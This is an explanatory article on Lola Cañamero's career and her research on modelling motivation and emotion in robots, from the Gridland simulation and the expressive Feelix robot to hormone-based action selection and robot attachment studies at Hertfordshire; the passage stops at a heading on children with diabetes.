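# Lola Cañamero: career and work on modelling emotion in robots

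## How did a philosophy student come to build robots with emotions?

Lola Cañamero is a computer scientist who first trained as a philosopher. She builds robots and simulated creatures whose behaviour depends on models of motivation and emotion. She has worked on the subject since 1995, mostly at the University of Hertfordshire in England, and has been a professor at CY Cergy Paris Université in France since September 2020. In this work, an emotion is a mechanism in the robot's program that does part of what emotions do in animals, such as registering a threat and changing what the animal does next. Whether a machine could feel anything is a separate question.

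Cañamero studied philosophy in Spain for seven years. In CY Initiative's *Emotion and robotics, focus on the research work of Professor Lola Cañamero* (2021), an interview about her career, she recalled wanting to understand how people come to know the world and decide how to act in it. She encountered artificial intelligence during her studies and thought it a good way to pursue the same questions. A philosopher who writes a hypothesis as a program can go beyond analysing concepts and run it to see what happens. Her degree was a Licenciatura, the Spanish undergraduate degree, from the Complutense University of Madrid, according to the biography published with her lecture *Affective Autonomous Robots and Interdisciplinary Research on Emotion* (2021). In *10 inspiring women of information and computer science*, a booklet of portraits from ETIS, the Cergy laboratory where she now works, she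 said she had wanted to be a biologist as a child. People also told her that philosophy and robotics were for men, but she did not care.

### From stored plans to bodies

For her doctorate Cañamero moved to France, to the computer science laboratory (LRI) of Université Paris-Sud (Paris XI). She worked on plan recognition, or working out what another agent intends from what it visibly does, and applied it to car driving. For example, if a car signals left and closes on the lorry in front, a program can infer that the driver means to overtake by comparing what it observes with stored step-by-step descriptions of overtaking and other manoeuvres. This is classical AI, which treats intelligence as explicit reasoning over stored knowledge. In the interview she described it as modelling reasoning the way people perceive it when they think.

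Some of this work was published after she had left Paris. Cañamero (1996), in *Plan recognition for decision support*, proposed a model of "keyhole" recognition, where the observer watches an agent that does nothing to make its plans clear. The model described the types of knowledge the task requires and how each is used in the reasoning, independently of any particular program. Such a description does not depend on having a body. When the paper appeared in June 1996, her address was the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, and she had already started on different work.

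The change began during her doctorate, when she spent a few months in Luc Steels's AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). There she met Rodney Brooks, who was on sabbatical from MIT. Steels and Brooks were founders of embodied AI, the approach that treats intelligence as arising from a body acting in a real environment. On this view, perception and movement are part of how a creature thinks, and a researcher who wants to explain intelligent behaviour has to study how the creature interacts with its surroundings as well as what goes on inside it. She told ETIS that Brooks's robots caught her attention because very simple machines dealt with the world in very complex ways.

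She went to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher in Brooks's group in 1995-1996. She probably worked in Brussels both before and after that year, first as a visiting doctoral student and then as a postdoc around 1997. The interview describes the months in Steels's laboratory during her thesis. The ETIS portrait describes a second postdoctoral post with Steels after MIT, and the lecture biography also lists postdoctoral fellowships with both men. *A hormonal model of emotions for behavior control* (Canamero, 1997), a technical report from the Brussels university, fits the later stay.

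Cañamero turned to emotion at MIT because of its possible role in making decisions. An autonomous robot chooses its own actions to satisfy its own needs, without step-by-step control by a person. It usually has more than one need, and these can conflict. For example, a robot that is low on energy may have to pass something that could damage it to reach its charger. Deciding from moment to moment which need to serve, and how, is called the problem of action selection. A classical program would compute an answer from goals that someone had written down. Cañamero was reading neuroscience that described a role for emotions in decision-making and social life, and it gave her the idea that an autonomous robot might need something similar.

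Cañamero continued to study the philosophical question of how an agent decides, first with a program that infers drivers' plans and then with a creature that has to keep itself alive. ExpertFile's *Dr Lola Canamero*, a profile from her Hertfordshire years, lists the questions she took into robotics, including how emotions evolved, how they affect behaviour and cognition, and whether they could help robots make good decisions.

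She signed her 1996 and 1997 papers as Dolores Cañamero. By the end of 2000 she was using Lola, the familiar form of Dolores, in print.

### Gridland

Her first model of emotion was a simulation. *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (Cañamero, 1997) describes an artificial creature living in a two-dimensional world called Gridland. The creature was a "newborn", the first stage of an experiment whose phases were to correspond roughly to an infant's cognitive stages. She worked within Marvin Minsky's Society of Mind framework, the theory that a mind consists of many simple processes, none intelligent alone.

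More than twenty years later, Cañamero reviewed the model critically. In *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (2019), she recounted that Gridland contained friendly creatures of the same kind and unfriendly ones that could attack, damage and kill. It also held resources the creatures needed to survive, obstacles that blocked access to them, and objects of various shapes. Much of this moved or changed, so each creature had to decide what to do in real time.

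The creature's behaviour starts from a simulated physiology, built on homeostatic variables. These are internal quantities, such as energy, that must stay within limits for the creature to keep working. Cañamero treated the physiology like a control system such as a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a set value and acts on the difference. In the same way, the creature has a need when a variable differs from its proper value.

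A motivation is the urge to act on such a need. Its strength depends on the size of the deficit and on what the creature perceives, so a moderate lack of energy can produce a stronger urge when food is in view. Motivations select the behaviour. Some behaviours are appetitive, a term from the study of animal behaviour for seeking and approaching what the animal needs, while others are consummatory, such as eating it. As the behaviour reduces the deficit, the urge weakens and another motivation can take over.

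This much would let a creature look after itself in a quiet world, but Gridland was not quiet, so Cañamero added a second layer of control to deal with events. When the creature recognised something significant, a basic emotion could become active and release synthetic hormones. A synthetic hormone is a number in the program that rises and decays over time and changes how other parts of the program work. Some hormones excited or inhibited the whole system, while others acted only on specific receptors. Motivation determined what the creature was trying to do, and an emotion could use these hormones to enable the selected behaviour or change its intensity.

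Cañamero drew on the psychologist Nico Frijda to decide what each emotion should do. Frijda held that the main function of emotion is to control action, and he divided this into four functions. Emotions signal that an event matters to one of the agent's concerns, and they detect difficulty in dealing with that event. When there is difficulty, they reset the priority of goals and reallocate resources. They do all this for every concern in parallel. Individual emotions have narrower functions. Anger blocks an influence from the environment, fear protects the agent against one, and sadness halts or delays an activity for which the agent is not ready. Frijda and colleagues had built their own computer model in the classical style. Cañamero gave the same functions to creatures built on the opposite principles, which she could do because the theory did not specify the underlying mechanism.

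Anger could help or harm the creature. A mechanism that blocks outside influences is useful to a creature under attack, and at ordinary levels each emotion would help to keep the homeostatic variables in range. But too much anger could make the creature bump into things and injure itself. In excess, the signal that made its behaviour more forceful could also disturb the neural network it used to recognise objects, by shifting some of the network's parameters for the worse. The creature was then in what Cañamero called a "confused" state and might interact with the wrong object.

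This result was more interesting than if the creature's emotions had always helped. The value of an emotion depended on its intensity and on the situation, and an experimenter can vary both. A psychologist who thinks anger is useful in one setting and harmful in another can, in principle, set the parameters and see how long the creature survives.

But Cañamero had written these functions into Gridland, so it could not show that they are the reason animals have emotions. She made much the same criticism herself. She argued that a model with ready-made emotional subsystems cannot explain how some features of emotion might emerge from other processes or as their side effects, and that it cannot identify the smallest set of mechanisms that would produce behaviour resembling emotion. The architecture also had so many interacting parts that it was hard to trace a particular behaviour to a particular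 mechanism.

### Feelix

By February 2000 Cañamero was publishing in the report series of the computer science department at the University of Aarhus in Denmark. In *Designing Emotions for Activity Selection* (Canamero, 2000), she argued that a designer should start with the environment, the decisions the agent has to make and the agent's architecture, and only then choose emotions according to how they would mediate between the agent and its surroundings. She had in mind emotions that change the agent's relation to its environment without changing the environment itself.

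*I Show You How I Like You* (Canamero and Fredslund, 2000), a second report published the same month, dealt with how emotion appears to other people, which had not been the point of Gridland. Cañamero had done the work with Jakob Fredslund while she was a visiting researcher at the department's LEGO-Lab and her home institution was still LRI in Paris. Their robot, Feelix (short for "FEEL, Interact, eXpress"), was a humanoid figure 70 centimetres tall, built from the LEGO Mindstorms kit. Its only task was to show emotions to the person sitting in front of it.

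Fredslund had already built Elektra, a LEGO robot with a smiley-like face. People, especially children, found its expressions easy to read, but they had to push coloured bricks into its chest to produce them. Cañamero and Fredslund wanted a more natural way for people to prompt expressions, as they explained in *How Does It Feel?*, a paper for a symposium in the autumn of 2000. They chose touch because handling things is so important in children's development, and they put the sensors under two large, smooth feet.

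Each sensor registered only whether someone was pressing it, so Feelix could not tell a pat from a blow. Cañamero and Fredslund therefore used the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's theory that the level of stimulation and changes in that level trigger emotions, whatever the stimulus is. For example, a sudden rise can produce startle or fear, and a high level that lasts too long produces distress or anger. They added two cases that Tomkins had not covered, with a persistently low level producing sadness and a moderate one producing happiness. The program timed the presses, counting those under 0.4 seconds as short, those up to five seconds as long and anything longer as very long.

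| Emotion | What the person did | Feelix's face |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | One or two short presses after a quiet spell | Eyebrows high, mouth narrow and very open |
| Fear | More frequent short presses | Eyebrows lowered, mouth wide and moderately open |
| Anger | Very long presses, or many short ones in quick succession | Eyebrows raised at the outer ends, mouth wide and moderately open, upper lip curved down |
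| Happiness | Gentle, long presses | Eyebrows straight, mouth curved up |
| Sadness | Little or no contact for a long period | Eyebrows fully lowered, mouth closed and curved down |

Every two seconds the program recalculated the intensity of all five emotions. The strongest became active if it passed a threshold, and the others were reset to zero. If none passed, the face stayed neutral. An emotion grew quickly for about ten seconds under continued stimulation, stayed near its peak for forty, and then declined, consistent with the view that basic emotions start fast and do not last. Raising or lowering the threshold gave Feelix a more "introverted" or "extroverted" temperament.

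The face had two eyebrows and two rubber-tube lips, which together could make four independent movements. Cynthia Breazeal's robot head Kismet, the best-known expressive robot of the period, could make 18. Cañamero and Fredslund deliberately kept their robot's face simple to find out how little a face needs for people to read emotions in it.

They tested that on 86 people: 41 children aged 9 to 10 and 45 participants aged 15 to 57, whom they counted as adults. Everyone first watched Feelix run through its five expressions and named each one in their own words. They then watched the sequence again, chose from a list of nine emotion words, and said whether the robot was reacting to something it liked or disliked. For comparison, participants also named the emotions in standard photographs of human faces, though only 14 of the children had time for that test. *I Show You How I Like You* (Cañamero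 and Fredslund, 2001), the journal version of the Aarhus report, gives the fullest account.

Using their own words, adults named 58% of the robot's expressions correctly and children 64%. When they chose from the list of nine words, the figures fell to 55% for adults and 48% for children. On the human photographs, adults scored 82% and children 70%. The fall surprised the researchers, who had expected the list to help, and it is odder still because the participants were seeing the faces for a second time. Even so, random guessing among nine words would be right only about 11% of the time, so the caricature conveyed a good deal.

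Those averages leave out fear, which almost nobody recognised (close to 0%). Including it lowers them by about ten points. Anger, happiness and sadness were the easiest to recognise. People took the fearful face for surprise, anxiety or sadness. The design partly explains this, since fear shared its lowered eyebrows with sadness and much of its mouth with anger. Cañamero and Fredslund also scored strictly, counting "anxiety" as a wrong answer for fear, although studies across cultures often group the two. They also noted that people confuse fear and surprise on human faces.

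Participants seem to have found it much easier to tell whether Feelix was reacting to something pleasant or unpleasant than to identify the particular emotion. They got the first right close to 100% of the time for every expression except surprise, which about two thirds of them took as negative.

Cañamero and Fredslund tested Feelix's facial expressions more rigorously than how people interacted with it by touch. They had only informal observations of the touching, and warned against treating them as conclusive. People quickly understood how to make Feelix look happy or sad, but took longer to distinguish the presses for surprise from those for fear, or fear from anger. Some pulled an angry face and pressed hard when they were trying to make the robot angry, though its sensors could not measure force. Others copied its expression to work out what it was, or said things like "ooh, poor you!"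 to it.

Feelix had none of the needs that drove the creatures in Gridland. It became sad when nobody had touched its feet for a while, but it didn't need touch to keep anything in balance. Cañamero had joined the University of Hertfordshire by the time the journal paper appeared in September 2001.

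## What did her Hertfordshire laboratory learn from robots that must keep themselves going?

Cañamero worked at the University of Hertfordshire from 2001 to 2020. According to her lecture biography, in 2007 she became Reader in Adaptive Systems, a senior British academic post just below professor, and head of the Embodied Emotion, Cognition and (Inter-)Action Lab, or EECAiA Lab. The laboratory was part of the computer science department's Adaptive Systems Research Group. She had been publishing with younger researchers at the university since 2002, five years before she became head of the lab.

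Cañamero supervised at least four people who completed doctorates. Hiolle (2015), in *A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction*, thanked her as main supervisor, and Khan (2020) thanked her as principal supervisor. O’Bryne (2013), in *Emotions, Motivation-Based Action Selection and Dynamic Environments*, named her as one of three supervisors. Lones (2016), in *Hormonal modulation of developmental plasticity in an epigenetic robot*, named her and Matthew Lewis as supervisors. Lewis, another member of the laboratory, was Khan's second supervisor. The University of Hertfordshire archive lists fifteen papers by Lewis and Cañamero, some with other authors, from 2013 to 2020.

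The university's record of Blanchard (2007), *The Role of Affect in Imitation*, lists no supervisor, but Blanchard and Cañamero published four papers together in the two years before it. Khan's dates come from EUTOPIA's *Imran Khan*, a profile from a later fellowship.

| Researcher | Position at Hertfordshire | Subject | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando Avila-García | University research scholarship | Choosing between needs, with the help of hormones | Papers with Cañamero, 2002–2007 |
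| Arnaud Blanchard | Thesis author | How affect influences a robot's imitation of others | Thesis 2007 |
| Claire O’Bryne | Doctoral student | Emotion and decisions in a robot under attack | Thesis 2013 |
| Antoine Hiolle | Doctoral student | Attachment between a robot and a human caregiver | Thesis 2015 |
| John Lones | Doctoral student | Hormones that adjust a robot to its surroundings | Thesis 2016 |
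| Luke Hickton | Doctoral studentship | Hormones acting directly on sensors and motors | Papers 2017–2020 |
| Imran Khan | Doctoral student | Social bonds and stress in groups of agents | 2015–2021 |

### Two needs and one robot

Much of the laboratory's work grew out of a problem that Avila-García and Cañamero described in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005). Cañamero chaired the symposium, which was part of a British AI society's convention at Hertfordshire. In her preface she complained that AI researchers usually studied either motivation or emotion and neglected how the two affect each other. Gridland had combined them, but in an architecture with too many parts to trace. The Hertfordshire robots started with a simplified version with two needs and no emotions.

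In the two-resource problem, a robot has to keep two homeostatic variables within limits by visiting two kinds of resource. This is about the simplest form of action selection. Avila-García and Cañamero used a LEGO Mindstorms robot in a walled arena one metre square, where bright patches on the floor served as heat and dark patches as food. The robot could warm up or feed only while on a patch, and it "died" if its temperature or energy fell to zero.

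While searching, the robot lost 0.2 points of each variable, on a scale from 0 to 100, at every step of its program. A step took about a quarter of a second, so a robot that only searched would use up full reserves in a little over two minutes. Feeding raised energy by one point per step but lowered temperature by 0.3 points, and warming up had the reverse effect. The robot therefore had to keep moving between feeding and warming up.

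The program calculated the strength of each motivation with one formula:

m = d + (d × α × c)

Here d is the deficit, c is the cue, or how strongly the robot perceives the matching resource, and the weight α determines how much cues count. All three range from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the cue by the deficit, a robot that doesn't need food ignores it, however much is in view.

Suppose a robot is crossing a food patch with an energy deficit of 0.5 and a temperature deficit of 0.6. It perceives food at a strength of 0.8 and no heat, and α is 1. Its motivation to feed is 0.5 + (0.5 × 1 × 0.8) = 0.9, while its motivation to warm up is just the deficit, 0.6. So it feeds, although it needs heat more. This is usually sensible, because the food is already there and the robot saves a second trip. After 15 steps, the energy deficit has fallen to 0.35 and the temperature deficit has risen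 to 0.645. The motivation to feed is now 0.63, which is lower than the motivation to warm up, so the robot leaves to look for heat.

### Two robots in one arena

A robot survived easily on its own, but when the researchers added a second, identical robot to the arena, both died easily. Cañamero later gave two main reasons. A robot standing on a patch blocked it, so the other could run out of energy close to food. The robots were also too opportunistic. They kept consuming the resource they needed less, because they happened to be on it, until it was too late to reach the one they needed more. This habit saved a lone robot a trip, but it became dangerous when the other robot might be occupying the next patch.

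Avila-García and Cañamero added a single synthetic hormone that changed what the robot perceived, without changing the robot's architecture or programming new behaviours for fleeing and fighting. The hormone's level was the sum of the robot's risk of death, which grew as its variables approached their lethal limits, and how strongly it detected its competitor.

As the hormone rose, α fell. In the example above, an α of 0.2 would give a motivation to feed of 0.58, which is below 0.6, so the robot would drive over the food and keep looking for heat. Normally the robot backed away when its bumpers were touched, but the hormone could make it ignore them when the competitor was in front of it, so it kept driving and pushed the competitor off the patch. A robot close to death still responded to its bumpers and backed away.

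Avila-García and Cañamero ran 16 trials of about five minutes each. With the hormone, the robot returned to a stable cycle of feeding and warming up. When it detected the competitor approaching, it would also leave a patch, drive straight at the competitor, and then push or turn away depending on its own condition. To an observer, the robot could seem to be defending its resources, aggressively when strong and fearfully when weak. The robot had not been programmed to defend anything, but the behaviour was only partly a surprise because the designers had chosen which sensors the hormone would affect, and when, with this situation in mind.

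In her 2019 review, Cañamero described the 2004 version of the experiment differently. The robots in that account could not detect each other or distinguish a collision with another robot from one with a wall. The hormone depended only on the robot's internal state. It still produced pushing and retreating, and survival improved greatly, but a robot could also push against a wall, and one stuck in a corner might keep pushing until it died. She compared this to misdirected anger in animals.

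Avila-García and Cañamero thought hormones had an advantage over learning and evolution, which overwrite an old solution with a new one. A hormone temporarily changes how an architecture works without changing the architecture itself, so the robot can behave one way alone and another way in company.

### A threat that has gone out of sight

Animals often stay wary after a predator has disappeared. Avila-García and Cañamero gave a robot a similar response by using another hormone that decayed more slowly.

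They added a third variable, integrity, which stood for undamaged tissue. A predator robot chased the prey and damaged it by touching a wire ring around its body. The prey could repair itself only in a "nest" in one corner of the arena, where each step lowered both energy and temperature by 0.4 points, twice as much as searching did. The two robots moved at the same speed, so the prey rarely escaped once an attack had begun. The predator still often damaged a faster prey and interrupted its feeding.

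The prey needed to act before it was hurt, but its predator sensor pointed forwards and the predator seldom passed in front of it. The hormone turned a brief sighting into a lasting signal. Each sighting released some hormone, and 98% of the existing hormone remained at each step, so half was left after about 34 steps, or nine seconds.

While the hormone lasted, it made the prey perceive its body as more damaged than it was. At its maximum level of 100, the hormone added 0.5 to the perceived deficit in integrity, on a scale from 0 to 1. An undamaged prey that had just seen the predator would then behave as if it had lost half its integrity, and would be much more attracted to the nest.

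The researchers tested this in another 16 runs lasting almost two hours in total. The prey with the hormone regulated its variables better. It spent significantly more time looking for the nest and recovering there, and it more often stopped feeding or warming up before it had had enough. Avila-García and Cañamero compared this to what biologists call apprehension, when an animal at risk pays less attention to foraging and more to defence. Cañamero later described the system as a simple model of how anxiety anticipates harm.

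In effect, the prey did better when it misread its own condition, because the error made it act early. The error also reduced its feeding time, and the best size for the error presumably depends on how often the predator comes. The researchers had set the hormone's release and decay rates by trial and error.

O’Bryne studied that question with a new set of LEGO robots, varying the amount of hormone and how far prey and predator could perceive. The same architecture performed differently depending on the robot's control system, body and environment. A level of anxiety that suits one prey may therefore be wrong for another with different sensors.

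None of these hormones copies a real one, and the robots have only two or three needs and operate on a square metre of floor. Cañamero accepts these limits because she wanted to study the dynamics of emotional modulation in the abstract, without reproducing its biology. She argues that simple models allow controlled tests, in which an experimenter can isolate a few variables and follow their effects from the robot's internal state to its behaviour. Using only robots also helps, because some aspects of an interaction cannot be isolated when one partner is a person.

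She relates the models to the neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous's theory that emotions are patterns of neuromodulation, or chemical changes in how neural circuits respond. On this view, emotion and cognition use the same brain structures. Fellous advised roboticists not to build emotions as separate modules and to give them their own time course, so that an emotion can outlast whatever triggered it. The prey robot follows both recommendations. It shows that a machine built this way can work, but it is not evidence that brains are built the same way.

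### Pleasure without need

Cañamero and Lewis asked whether pleasure could also help a robot survive. Earlier models, including some from her own group, had mostly treated pleasure as a signal that the robot was satisfying a need. But people enjoy many things they do not need, so they also asked whether that kind of enjoyment could be useful.

For this study, published in 2016, they used a small humanoid robot called Nao, which walked around a walled space looking for coloured balls that stood for food and water. Food restored its energy and water restored its hydration. If the robot fell over, it had to get up again. Pleasure was another synthetic hormone that acted on perception. It changed how attractive a resource was to the robot, and so how likely the robot was to interact with it.

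Cañamero distinguished three kinds of pleasure in the model:

- **Pleasure from meeting a need.** The robot released the hormone as its deficits shrank, which encouraged it to continue an activity that was going well.
- **Constant pleasure.** The hormone stayed at a fixed level whatever the robot did. This served as a control condition, and she compared it to the effect of a drug or to a pathological state.
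- **Purely hedonic pleasure.** The robot received a set extra amount of hormone for the act of eating or drinking, regardless of how much it needed the food or water.

Across three sets of experiments, the researchers made food and water equally abundant, equally scarce or unequal, and changed how easy each was to reach. They also varied whether the abundant or the scarce resource gave more pleasure.

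The best kind of pleasure depended on the environment. In some easy environments, the robot regulated its variables better when pleasure was as high as possible. In others, a constant, moderate level worked best, even though it carried no information about the robot's needs. When one resource was much harder to find than the other, the robot did better when it got purely hedonic pleasure from the scarcer one.

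That last result has a plausible explanation. If water is rare and the robot finds some while slightly more hungry than thirsty, it should still drink a lot, because its next search for water may be long. Its current hunger and thirst don't indicate how long that search will take, and extra enjoyment of water partly makes up for this missing information.

Pleasure also let the robot manage persistence (staying with a task until the need is satisfied) separately from opportunism (taking a less urgent resource because it is there). In the LEGO robots' formula, a larger α increased both, so the robot stayed longer on a patch but could also be distracted more easily by resources it needed less. Separate control is useful when persistence helps the robot but distraction does harm.

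Cañamero concluded that researchers should look beyond the common idea of pleasure as a reward or a sign of usefulness. The study partly supports her, because pleasure unconnected to any need did help this robot. But the robot had only two needs. The experimenters also decided which resource it would enjoy more, so the experiment does not explain how an animal would come to enjoy the scarce one.

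### Adapting to new surroundings and to others

A robot that designers have tuned for one environment may behave unsuitably, or even dangerously, in another. Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2017) tried to avoid this with a model in which the robot's surroundings alter its hormone receptors, and with them its response to the hormones. The model draws on epigenetics, the study of how conditions during an organism's life change the way its genes work without changing the genes themselves. In the thesis, Lones reported that this approach allowed a single architecture to adapt quickly to a range of conditions without explicit knowledge of the environment.

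Hickton criticised the earlier robots because their hormones changed how the program interpreted a sensor's reading, but not how the sensor itself worked. In mammals, stress widens the pupils, which changes what the animal can see. *A Flexible Component-Based Robot Control Architecture for Hormonal Modulation of Behaviour* (Hickton, Lewis and Cañamero, 2017) proposed hormones that act on individual parts of the robot.

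Their main example was a short-term map of nearby objects, in which the robot's confidence in each reading fades with time. A rise in the hormone would lower that confidence further, make the map more sensitive to movement and speed up the motors. With less confidence in its map, the robot would look around more, so its behaviour would resemble anxiety. When they published this design, they were still running the first tests of whether the map helped a robot survive.

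Khan worked on agents that live in groups. Stress can be useful to such an agent but harmful if unregulated. According to the social buffering hypothesis, support from others helps keep stress under control, and the hormone oxytocin appears to play a part. Khan and Cañamero (2022), in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents*, modelled this process and concluded that its long-term success depends on how agents perceive affective contact in context. By then, Cañamero was listing addresses at both Hertfordshire and Cergy.

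## How did she work with psychologists, children and psychiatrists?

While at Hertfordshire, Cañamero took part in three European research projects with people who study emotion in humans and other primates. The biography in CY Cergy Paris University's *e-Guest Lecture* (2021) lists all three among the projects in which she had principal investigator and coordinating roles. The project records suggest that her part in them varied a lot.

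HUMAINE was a network of research groups working on "emotion-oriented systems", or computer systems that register, model or influence people's emotional states. It tried to combine knowledge from different disciplines through workshops and joint research. One of its six themes, emotion in cognition and action, was close to Cañamero's own subject. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists Queen's University Belfast as coordinator and Hertfordshire as one of 28 participants. The University of Hertfordshire's project register lists Cañamero as principal investigator from January 2004 to December 2007, with René te Boekhorst as co-investigator. The funding was £8,300, which probably paid for meetings rather than robots.

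### FEELIX GROWING

Her role in FEELIX GROWING was much larger. The project reused the name of her LEGO robot and studied how emotions develop in humans, other primates and robots. Cañamero spoke for the Hertfordshire computer science school as coordinator in CORDIS's *EU project to develop emotionally aware robots*, an article from the project's launch. The project had €2.5 million for three and a half years and was due to end in May 2010. Hertfordshire received about a quarter of the money, according to CORDIS's *Robots in touch with your emotions*. The eight other participants included the University of Portsmouth, the French research centre CNRS, the university in Cergy that Cañamero later joined, and Aldebaran, maker of the Nao robot.

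Cañamero argued that robots living with people should develop alongside them instead of being taught everything in advance. For example, a robot could gradually learn whether someone who bursts into tears prefers to be comforted or left alone. In one demonstration, small wheeled robots followed a researcher as young animals follow their mother, and learned from the way the researcher moved whether to stay close or keep their distance.

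She worked on emotional development with the psychologists Kim Bard, of Portsmouth, and Jacqueline Nadel. They studied attachment, the bond between an infant and a caregiver. John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, described the caregiver as a "secure base" from which the infant can explore and to which it can return when distressed. He also treated attachment as a control system, in which the infant's distress triggers behaviour that brings the caregiver closer. This suited Cañamero's robots, which already worked by keeping internal variables within limits.

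### A robot that calls for comfort

The main robot model of attachment came from Antoine Hiolle. In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions* (2012), Hiolle, Cañamero, Bard and colleagues used an Aibo, a dog-like robot made by Sony, on a children's play mat covered with toys. They left out much of attachment theory, including fear of strangers and distress at separation, and concentrated on one variable, arousal, which measured how much difficulty the robot had in learning what was in front of it.

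The robot took in colour, distance and touch. One neural network tried to recall the current pattern of readings from memory, while another tried to sort it into a category. The program then calculated arousal as the average of two quantities:

A = (S + C) / 2

S is surprise, the difference between what the robot perceives and what the memory network recalls. C is how much the sorting network has to change its connections to fit the new pattern. Both are large for an unfamiliar object and shrink as the robot learns it, and arousal rises and falls with them.

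The program smoothed arousal over time, so a single odd reading would not change the robot's behaviour. When arousal was at or below 0.2, the robot turned to the right to find something new. Between 0.2 and 0.6 it stayed still and learned. From 0.6 upwards it moved its head to look for a human face, and a sharp rise made it bark. A person could calm it by stroking its back or showing their face. Doing both lowered its arousal twice as fast as doing one, and the effect faded once the person stopped.

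The researchers first tested whether the caregiver's behaviour affected what the robot learned. In ten runs of ten minutes each, an experimenter answered every call. In another ten, the experimenter gave the robot a few strokes at the start, then left it alone. Average surprise was 0.35 with the attentive caregiver and 0.65 without, so the robot that received more care had learned the mat better. This was partly because a robot looking for a face was not looking at the toys, and also came across more unfamiliar things to learn as it searched.

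The result depended on the kind of learning Hiolle and colleagues had chosen. Both networks settled only after several exposures to a pattern, and the researchers acknowledged that a robot able to learn from a single exposure would not have shown the same effect.

### Visitors at the Science Museum

They then took two versions of the robot to the London Science Museum for three days. The "needy" robot called for attention often, while the "independent" one seldom did. They differed mainly in how long comfort lasted. After a person stopped comforting the robot, its comfort level halved in about 14 program steps in the needy version and about 138 in the independent one. The independent robot's arousal also rose more slowly.

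Twenty-one adults aged 19 to 60 spent three minutes with each robot. Half met the needy robot first, and nobody was told how the two differed. After each session they rated the robot on a five-point scale.

| Average rating | Needy robot | Independent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 |
| Ease of interaction | 3.45 | 2.09 |
| Reactivity | 3.43 | 2.16 |
| Willingness to assist | 3.56 | 3.00 |
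| Autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 |
| Predictability | 2.93 | 2.47 |

The researchers reported that every difference except the one in predictability was statistically significant, though the difference in willingness to assist was borderline. Participants under 30 saw a clear difference in autonomy, while those aged 30 and over rated the two robots about the same. The researchers suspected that the older group understood the word differently.

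Hiolle and colleagues concluded that people cared more for the needy robot, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people liked it more. The robot's touch sensors recorded somewhat more contact for the needy version, but the difference was not significant. An independent coder who did not know the hypotheses watched 100 seconds of video from the sessions and found that people made significantly fewer negative gestures towards the needy robot, such as holding it back or handling it roughly. The difference in positive gestures fell just short of significance.

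It is also hard to tell whether people responded to the robot's need or just to its liveliness, because the needy robot reacted faster and more often, and participants noticed. Hiolle and colleagues suggested a comparison with a robot that explored at random to help separate the two explanations. The instructions may also have influenced participants, who heard beforehand that a "baby" robot was exploring with its caregiver's help and that stroking it would calm it down. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people would look after such a robot without being asked. The researchers also pointed out that museum visitors may have been unusually keen on new technology.

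### Adapting to a caregiver

A robot with a fixed temperament will suit some people better than others. Cañamero argued in 2006, with Arnaud Blanchard and Nadel, that a robot with too much autonomy might behave "selfishly" and be badly adapted to the people around it. But a robot that constantly asks for help is a nuisance to someone who is busy. In *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014) tried to let the robot find its own balance between autonomy and asking for help.

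They used a Nao robot, which stepped sideways along a table and learned the coloured objects on it. To compare the needy and independent versions of the robot fairly, they replaced the human caregiver with a program that answered every call after one second. The program answered by changing the variables that normally registered a face and a touch.

With only a few objects on the table, both robots moved along it at about the same pace, but the needy one required comfort far more often. With more objects, the independent robot took 140 seconds to go through the setup twice, and the needy one took 170. The needy robot spent longer in front of new objects, and the researchers concluded that the needy robot learned more while the independent one explored more. They based the conclusion about learning on the time the robot spent and its falling arousal, and did not run a separate memory test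 at the end. Each robot made ten runs in each setting, and the paper describes one representative run for each case and reports that the others were very similar.

For the adaptive version, they added an estimate of how responsive the caregiver was, which we can call R. It ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. It rose when a call brought comfort and fell when nobody answered. R then determined how quickly comfort faded:

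β = 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − R)

β is the share of comfort left after each step. It starts at 0.85, so comfort fades by 15% per step. If the caregiver always answers, R approaches 1 and comfort fades by nearly 30% per step, so the robot becomes aroused again sooner and calls more often. If the caregiver ignores the robot, comfort lasts longer and it calls less.

This worked as planned in five runs with the experimenter as caregiver. In a typical run, the experimenter answered every call for the first 150 seconds, and the robot became needier. After the experimenter left two calls unanswered, the robot became more independent, and the effect of comfort lasted longer when the experimenter next gave it.

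The designers chose the direction of the change. Their choice makes sense for a robot that should not pester people, but it's a less obvious model of a child. In Bowlby's account, a reliable caregiver gives the infant the confidence to explore. This robot responded to a reliable caregiver by exploring less and asking for more comfort, although it also spent more time learning.

### Is there a best way to care for an infant?

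Attachment researchers have usually classified the bond between infant and caregiver as more or less secure, mainly using the Strange Situation, a test in which a child of about one year is left with a stranger and then reunited with the caregiver. Cañamero and her colleagues thought this emphasis on classification was too narrow. In their view, no "golden standard" of caregiving produces a good bond with every infant. The style that works depends on the child, for example on how the child deals with stress, and is strongly influenced by society and culture.

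The robots support part of this by showing how it could be true. Two learners that differ only in how they process comfort can need very different amounts of it to make the same progress. An experimenter can also hold everything else constant, which nobody can do with families.

But the researchers had built the two robots to use comfort differently, so the same care was unlikely to suit both. Their claim that the patterns of behaviour were equally valid also depends on valuing exploration and careful learning about equally. The robots also had no culture. In the 2014 paper, the idea appears as a principle taken from psychology, before any of the experiments. Cañamero wrote in 2019 that the interdisciplinary work pointed in the same direction, which is reasonable, but it would take studies of children to establish whether the idea is true of them.

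Most attachment research had studied distress caused by a stranger. She thought the robot studies also benefited psychology by examining the milder stress of learning something new and how a caregiver could help with it.

### Children with diabetes

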